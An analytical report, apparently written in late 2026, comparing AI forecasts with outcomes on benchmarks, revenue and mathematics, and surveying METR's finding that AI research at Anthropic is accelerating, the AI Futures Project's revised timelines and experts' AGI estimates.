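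The experts did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hardest section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% means eight. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had solved one each.

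Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did better. LEAP's data clearly support this for the public. The difference between experts and superforecasters is small, and superforecasters did slightly better on the time horizon. Working in AI also made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and industry staff, only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

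The misses also fit an older pattern. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* scores 38 questions from a tournament that the institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Both also overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

Some people did predict the FrontierMath results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, most of them recruited through posts on X and an AI newsletter. They were enthusiasts, and half expected HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2030.

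| Test | What it measures | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | machine learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |

They had seen a starting score of 24% on FrontierMath, while LEAP's panelists had seen 19%, which explains some of their advantage over the panelists. They were too optimistic about only one of the five tests.

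Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equally large advance would take a score of 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who adds two points expects 12%.

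### Revenue, jobs and growth

A company's models could score well on tests without making a useful product, so revenue is a valuable check. Forecasters underestimated revenue too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July.

Even the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey underestimated revenue growth. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in revenue by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when $6.4 billion would have been closer, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

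Todd may have overcorrected. He now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 could be too high.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by late 2026. However, Murphy and colleagues cite evidence of less entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI. They also cite an estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025, but this came from spending on AI, such as on data centers, and doesn't show that AI was doing much of the economy's work. It is too early to judge the longer-range forecasts. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued.

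### Mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey estimated that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose it in 2000 as one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and people had solved only one of the seven. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

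Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) survey asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other two groups gave similar answers. If the chance rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in about 2038. That is 16 years earlier than the AI Impacts date from less than a year before, although LEAP's milestone was easier to reach because substantial help counted.

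A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, since one in ten events with that forecast should happen. The short-term forecasts are also hard to judge because the institute can't award a prize until at least two years after publication. Many panelists with low forecasts thought this rule made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet. But the rule can't explain the 60% forecast for 2040, and a quarter of experts put the chance for 2040 below about 30%.

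Some panelists based their forecasts on the past record of one solution in 25 years. Others, including a mathematician, thought that these problems required new ideas and that LLMs could only recombine known techniques. Several said that AI would need a different architecture, such as a neurosymbolic one. One of them predicted that the main delay would come from researchers who were doing well with LLMs and would be slow to accept that alternatives deserved their time.

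This panelist accepted much of the redirection argument and still expected a long wait. But OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes about a year after the survey, before the field had turned to anything else. Todd had also thought such a result unlikely, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having original insights.

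### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published a scenario at the other extreme, AI 2027, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own predictions for 2025 with what happened.

They gave each quantity a multiplier, with 1 meaning it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 meaning half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when they published. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, so a simple calculation gives a multiplier of 2/6, or about 0.33.

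| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall multiplier depends on how the individual ones are combined. Across all predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to group related predictions into categories and combine those, which gives 58% to 66%. Their headline figure was roughly 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

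Such grades can depend heavily on which version of a forecast is used, as the time horizon shows. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it placed at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months (21/0.65) and happen in late 2027. Events it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they think computing power and research staff will grow more slowly.

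The scenario was meant to describe the most likely course of events, but both authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so a pace somewhat below 100% is roughly what they should have expected. The scenario has been much closer to events than the median LEAP expert's forecast was on FrontierMath. However, the grades cover its more ordinary predictions, and good forecasts of things like 2025 revenue are little evidence for its most controversial claim, that AI will speed up its own development enough to reach superintelligence within a year.

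### Company leaders

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher impression. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and graded only one as correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who doesn't run an AI company, made that prediction.

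| Leader | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | missed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | his company solves a Millennium Prize Problem within about 18 months of January 2025 | OpenAI did it two months after that |
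| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | open |
| Altman | AGI by January 2029 | open |
| Hassabis | AGI 5 to 10 years from August 2025 | open |

Hassabis correctly predicted that Navier–Stokes, which his company was working on, would be solved, and he was nearly right about when. Many LEAP panelists with high forecasts for the Millennium Prize question cited his remark, while most of those with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. In July 2025, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt also predicted AI's advances in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

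The Ledger's grades and Todd's verdict are compatible. The Ledger grades by deadline, so a leader whose predictions all came true a year late would score zero. Todd looks at the length of the delay and suggests that anyone who read "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. The Ledger's sample is also tiny and deliberately drawn from the loudest predictions.

Todd's rule of tripling the predicted time moves the open predictions later. In January 2025, Amodei spoke of a deadline at most three years away. Tripling that gives the end of 2033, and tripling Altman's four years gives the beginning of 2037. Both are well before 2047, the date for HLMI from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But a rule that worked for predictions about the next few months may fail for AGI, where an unforeseen obstacle could add decades.

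### Whether slow benchmark forecasts mean slow AGI forecasts

Adjusting experts' AGI forecasts for past errors gives earlier or later dates depending on the test used. In summer 2025, experts expected AI to need about five and a half years to score 75% on FrontierMath, and it needed at most about 14 months. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also took a quarter to a fifth of the expected time, the 24 years from the 2023 survey would shrink to about five or six, and HLMI would arrive around 2028 or 2029. A similar calculation from SWE-bench Verified would move the experts' dates later, because Epoch AI's forecasters were too optimistic about that test.

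People who design benchmarks favor tasks that a program can mark, and developers can most easily train a model on those same tasks by rewarding correct answers. Some LEAP panelists gave this as a reason to expect fast progress in mathematics. That reason applies much less to managing a team or advising a client. Even RE-Bench, which is supposed to represent AI research, consists of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas real projects can involve millions of lines of code. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests tend to rise together, so several forecasts that miss in the same direction are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes.

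Scores can also exaggerate how wrong a forecaster was. They usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. If a score climbs from 20% to 80% in a year, a forecaster who is only six months late will be wrong by about 30 points. Once models reach 94%, the test can hardly measure further progress, even if the models are still far from AGI.

AGI also requires much higher reliability across many more kinds of work. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert expects this by 2050, assuming it happens this century. A model that succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks would complete eight in a row only 17% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Difficulty with a single group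 of occupations could delay AGI for years, even if every published score were excellent.

However, two of the results came from outside benchmarks. Success on test questions carried over to open problems in mathematics, though many panelists thought it would not. Customers also paid for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, which is hard to explain if the models were good only at tests. These results are some evidence that models that do well on tests can also do useful work, but mathematics is an unusually favorable case, and $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of US GDP.

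Epoch AI's survey provides the most direct evidence on the inference. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the 2025 questions. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away if they consider tests a poor guide to it. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades partly on those grounds. The results of 2025 and 2026 give him little reason to change his mind, but they give a strong reason to anyone whose late date for AGI depended on expecting slow progress in mathematics and coding.

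These comparisons also come from a period when LLMs kept improving. Forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, mainly because they underestimated LLMs. The comparisons don't show whether forecasters also underestimate the methods that researchers would turn to if LLMs stalled.

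## Evidence of faster AI research and revised forecasts, November 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, which affects the redirection argument in two ways. LLMs might improve fast enough to reach AGI before any stall. If they did stall, automated researchers could help look for another method, help that nobody had after the earlier failures. In November 2026 METR published a report measuring this shift at Anthropic, and OpenAI published one about itself. METR's report led the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, to bring its forecasts forward sharply.

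### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

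The main measurement is growth in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
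| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. But this is progress on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks broader ability. Anthropic's models also score so high on many of the benchmarks that they leave little room to measure improvement.

An acceleration can be a single jump or a lasting change of pace, and only the second justifies much earlier forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the publicly released models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, but he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew the graph of METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a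 jump at Mythos combined with a 1.63-fold increase in pace also fits well. In that case, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's estimate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR's team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders also can't tell whether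 Anthropic was refining LLMs or had found something more novel.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but withholding the estimate left readers with a poor idea of how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

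### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the output of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, sets out the reasoning. It goes roughly as follows in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find methods that get more out of it. Suppose each accounted for half of past progress. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
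2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace is proportional to √(labor × experiment computing power). With the computing power unchanged, two to three times the pace takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra guesses, the necessary speed-up in labor is about tenfold.

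The result of the second step depends heavily on its assumption of equal importance. If the exponent on labor were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the pace would take about 5 times the labor, and if it were 0.3, about 39 times.

Cotra's guess is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. The amount of code is easier to measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before.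 Others at METR disagree with him.

### What OpenAI's agents completed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, looks at individual research tasks. The company estimated how often its agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that after seven months, coding agents succeeded more often at longer tasks than they had at shorter ones at the start. Their estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

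The 46% covers only work that researchers handed to agents, not all of OpenAI's research, so it leaves out most decisions about what to study. The trend is also hard to interpret. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, but they may also have learned which tasks agents can do, which would exaggerate it. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers did see "signs of life".

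### The AI Futures Project's dates, April 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to AGI, but the bar is higher.

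AI 2027 puts superintelligence at the end of 2027, earlier than the group's median forecast. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had moved to 2028. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander, also a member, suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they expected.

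Even the most likely year may have been too early. In the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter pointed out that the group wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. Suppose a step has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 25% chance of taking two and a 25% chance of taking six. One month is the most likely length, so a scenario written this way with ten such steps lasts ten months. But the ten steps would take 25 months on average, and the chance that every step would take only one month is less than one in a thousand.

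A blogger called titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind the scenario in June 2025. One version of the model assumed that AI's time horizon would double again and again, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, *n* doublings take

50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* gets, the total never reaches 50 months, so the assumption alone guarantees an infinite time horizon within about four years. AI's starting ability hardly affects the forecast. Going from 15-minute tasks to one-month tasks takes about 31 months, and starting with tasks a thousand times shorter adds only 12 more, compared with 50 more if the doubling time stayed at five months. The criticism is mathematically correct. A trend can speed up, but a forecast should depend more than this on what AI can do today.

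In December 2025 the group replaced this model with a new one, which has three stages:

1. *Automating coding.* AI takes over more and more of the programming, so researchers can run experiments sooner. This stage ends with the Automated Coder.
2. *Automating research taste.* Research taste is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-leads the forecasting, assumed that a top researcher's taste was about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. This stage ends with SAR.
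3. *Feedback.* Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, while new ideas get harder to find. Progress explodes if the first effect is stronger.

The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

News stories then reported that the group had moved its AGI forecast from 2027 to 2034. The stories compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's date for superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI. Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved from 2028 to around 2030.

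The group moved its dates earlier again in April 2026 and slightly earlier in August. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added methods based on companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months. He thought the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For the part above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

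His evidence for an uplift of 2 was thin. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average estimate in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but conceded that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

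| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | most likely in 2027, Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | median November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technology allows, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

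### Why METR's estimate surprised the model

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's figures to estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. This is lower than METR's factor of 2 because AI caused only about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects multiply, the factor of 2 splits into 2^0.8 (1.74) for AI and 2^0.2 (1.15) for everything else. Taking 80% of the increase in METR's main estimate gives nearly the same answer (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

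Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Cotra's simple formula shows why. Kokotajlo's August figures imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by November. Even if all research work sped up as much as coding, which is a generous assumption, methods would improve √2.5, or about 1.6, times as fast. If methods account for half to two thirds of progress, the overall speed-up would be only 1.3 to 1.4. A speed-up of 1.7 would require an uplift of about four to six across all research work, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

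Other people were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates Kokotajlo had used, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The group has not settled on why its model was wrong. In December it had assumed a smaller speed-up before full automation, which made its forecasts later, and that change now looks like a mistake.

### The forecasts of November 10

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating from the new data to a date for SAR:

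| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of an intelligence explosion by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
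| Keep only runs of the August model that match 1.7 | median February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data about Anthropic, some of it from staff surveys or the company's own models. For example, Anthropic used ratings from its models to estimate in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Almost any curve fitted to such a fast rise gives an early date.

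The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. The group ran its model with many combinations of inputs and kept the runs in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 would have reached that level, so the early date comes from combinations the group had considered unlikely in August. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs gave later dates.

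Filtering the runs also treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, and thinks METR's finding is four times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. She should then raise her estimate from 4% to about 14%, not to 100%. The group had good reasons to revise its forecast by more than this, since it had other evidence and its model had just failed badly, but a failed model is a weak basis for a new forecast, whether its predictions were too high or too low.

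In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but not with all of it. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, absent a slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR had ignored earlier evidence. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

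His lower odds seem better supported than the group's. METR's 1.4 for all developers suggests that progress elsewhere has accelerated less, or that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low for a fair comparison. And a company can double its pace on well-specified tasks without getting much closer to replacing its best researchers, who spend much of their time on badly specified ones. Still, even a 30% or 40% chance of SAR in 2027 is far higher than most forecasters would have given a year earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would involve a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. METR has since found a break in the trend, but outsiders can't tell whether a breakthrough caused it because of the redactions.

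### Whether AI could find the next paradigm

An AI that speeds up work on LLMs might not help much in replacing them. Developers can train AI to run experiments and raise test scores, because success at these tasks is easy to measure. But researchers looking for a new paradigm have to choose among ideas that all perform badly at first. Neural networks were impractical for most problems for decades after backpropagation became widely known, and a researcher who cared only about current scores would have dropped them.

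The direct evidence suggests that AI models are poor judges of research ideas. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model barely did better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. Models had improved greatly at mathematics and coding over the same period, but apparently not at judging research proposals.

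The test is small, and it covers safety proposals rather than new learning algorithms. The August update from Lifland and colleagues also mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable outcomes. Both results could be right, because models may be good at predicting which experiment will raise a score but poor at judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

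AI might not need good judgment if it can try enough ideas. Cotra estimates that labor at Anthropic has become about ten times more productive, while computing power for experiments has not. This favors ideas that need a lot of thought but only small experiments, as many alternatives to LLMs do. For example, the small networks that solve ARC puzzles train in hours on a few chips. DeepMind has already shown that a machine can find a better reinforcement learning rule than people had, at least for video games. A thousand automated researchers could each develop a different neglected idea until it worked or clearly failed.

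This works best when a small experiment predicts what will happen at a larger scale. The brain-inspired networks of 2025 did well on one set of puzzles and much worse on a harder set, so thousands of small successes might include many false leads. Somebody would still have to decide which successes to scale up. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't remove this difficulty, because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty, but there is no equivalent check for whether a small learning algorithm will grow into AGI.

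If LLMs stalled, they would keep the research ability they already had. Even at their late-2026 level, they could write code, run experiments and read old papers for anyone pursuing another approach, so a new method would probably mature faster than neural networks did. If they merely doubled the pace at which people find large advances, the nine-year median wait from Alexander's Lindy calculation would fall to about four and a half years. But the agents are expensive to run, so a loss of investors would limit their use. The weakness that caused the stall could also make the models worse at research. For example, a model that can't learn from months of experience might be poor at a project that takes years.

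Faster research could also make the stall come sooner. If LLMs have a ceiling below AGI, a lab working at twice the speed will reach it in half the time, and the search for something else will start earlier. If there is no such ceiling, automated researchers may improve LLMs all the way to SAR. A SAR would by definition be at least as useful to a company as its best human researchers, so if AGI needed another paradigm, the SAR should be able to look for one. People would then disagree about whether LLMs had failed, because LLMs would have designed the final system but might have nothing else in common with it.

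## Expert estimates of AGI compared, December 2026

By December 2026, published estimates of when AGI will arrive ranged from a date already past to the second half of the century, so whether AGI is closer than experts think depends on which experts are meant. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can take over AI research in 2027, and the typical leader in AI safety gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The median expert on the LEAP panel says 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

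The table lists the main estimates. The LEAP figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Futures Project figures are from Lifland and colleagues, and the AI Impacts figures are from Grace and colleagues. Two rows come from forecasting sites, one from Metaculus and one from Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Who | Asked | Milestone | Condition | Median | Spread |
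|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (6 authors) | November 2026 | SAR, then TED-AI | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 for SAR | 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |
| Amodei, Altman and Hassabis | January to August 2025 | each leader's own | none stated | none given | dates from 2026 to 2035 |
| Metaculus (about 1,900 people) | mid-2026 | one system passes four tests | none | November 2030 | quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 |
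| AI safety leaders (59) | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025's jobs | none | 2033 | middle half of answers 2031 to 2036 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | the same four tests | none | none given | mean of 2036 |
| Steven Byrnes | 2025 | AGI from a new paradigm | none | none given | "probably 5–25 years" |
| LEAP superforecasters (up to 60) | April to May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | it happens before 2100 | 2047 | not given |
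| LEAP experts (about 200 or more) | April to May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | it happens before 2100 | 2050 | quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
| AI Impacts (1,714 on HLMI, 774 on FAOL) | 2023 | HLMI or FAOL | no major disruption to science (HLMI only) | 2047 for HLMI, 2116 for FAOL | 10% chance by 2027 for HLMI, 2037 for FAOL |
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | human-level AI | none | none given | at least a decade, "probably much more" |
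| Ege Erdil | 2025 | AGI | none | several decades away | not given |

The last column mixes different kinds of uncertainty. The quartiles for Metaculus and LEAP show how unsure forecasters are about the date. The range for AI safety leaders shows how much 59 people's medians differ. If all 59 medians were 2033, the range would be that single year, even if each person thought AGI might well take until 2100.

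### LEAP's forecast of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it did. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two requirements:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
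- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

So the AI would have to beat nine out of ten tax accountants at nearly everything an accountant does at a desk. If the accountant costs $60 an hour, the AI could cost up to $300 for the same hour's work. It would have to meet the same standard for lawyers, editors, air traffic controllers and everyone else whose work is mainly non-physical. A footnote to the results describes the milestone as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That version requires more skill but omits the cost limit and the word "every".

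The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and leaves a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is where the conditional chance reaches

0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If their uncertainty has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

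These conversions are approximate because group medians do not combine exactly. Suppose a panel has three members. Eve gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does, Fay says 80% and 2075, and Gus says 50% and 2040. The group medians are 80% and 2050, which the method above converts to 2057. But Eve's unconditional median is about 2052, Fay's is around 2080, and Gus does not reach 50% until the end of the century, so the median of the three is around 2080. The method works much better if the people who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. That seems a reasonable guess about the real panel, so 2057 is probably close.

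Panelists were also forecasting a majority vote on whether AGI exists. This works better than LEAP's question about scenarios, which required predicting shares of the vote, because the result is yes or no. But people already disagree about whether AGI exists, and a majority might take years to form after a system met the definition. It is also unclear who would vote, since *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, which would end more than two decades before 2050. Most panelists presumably ignored the vote and answered as if the question were about AGI itself.

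### The AI safety leaders

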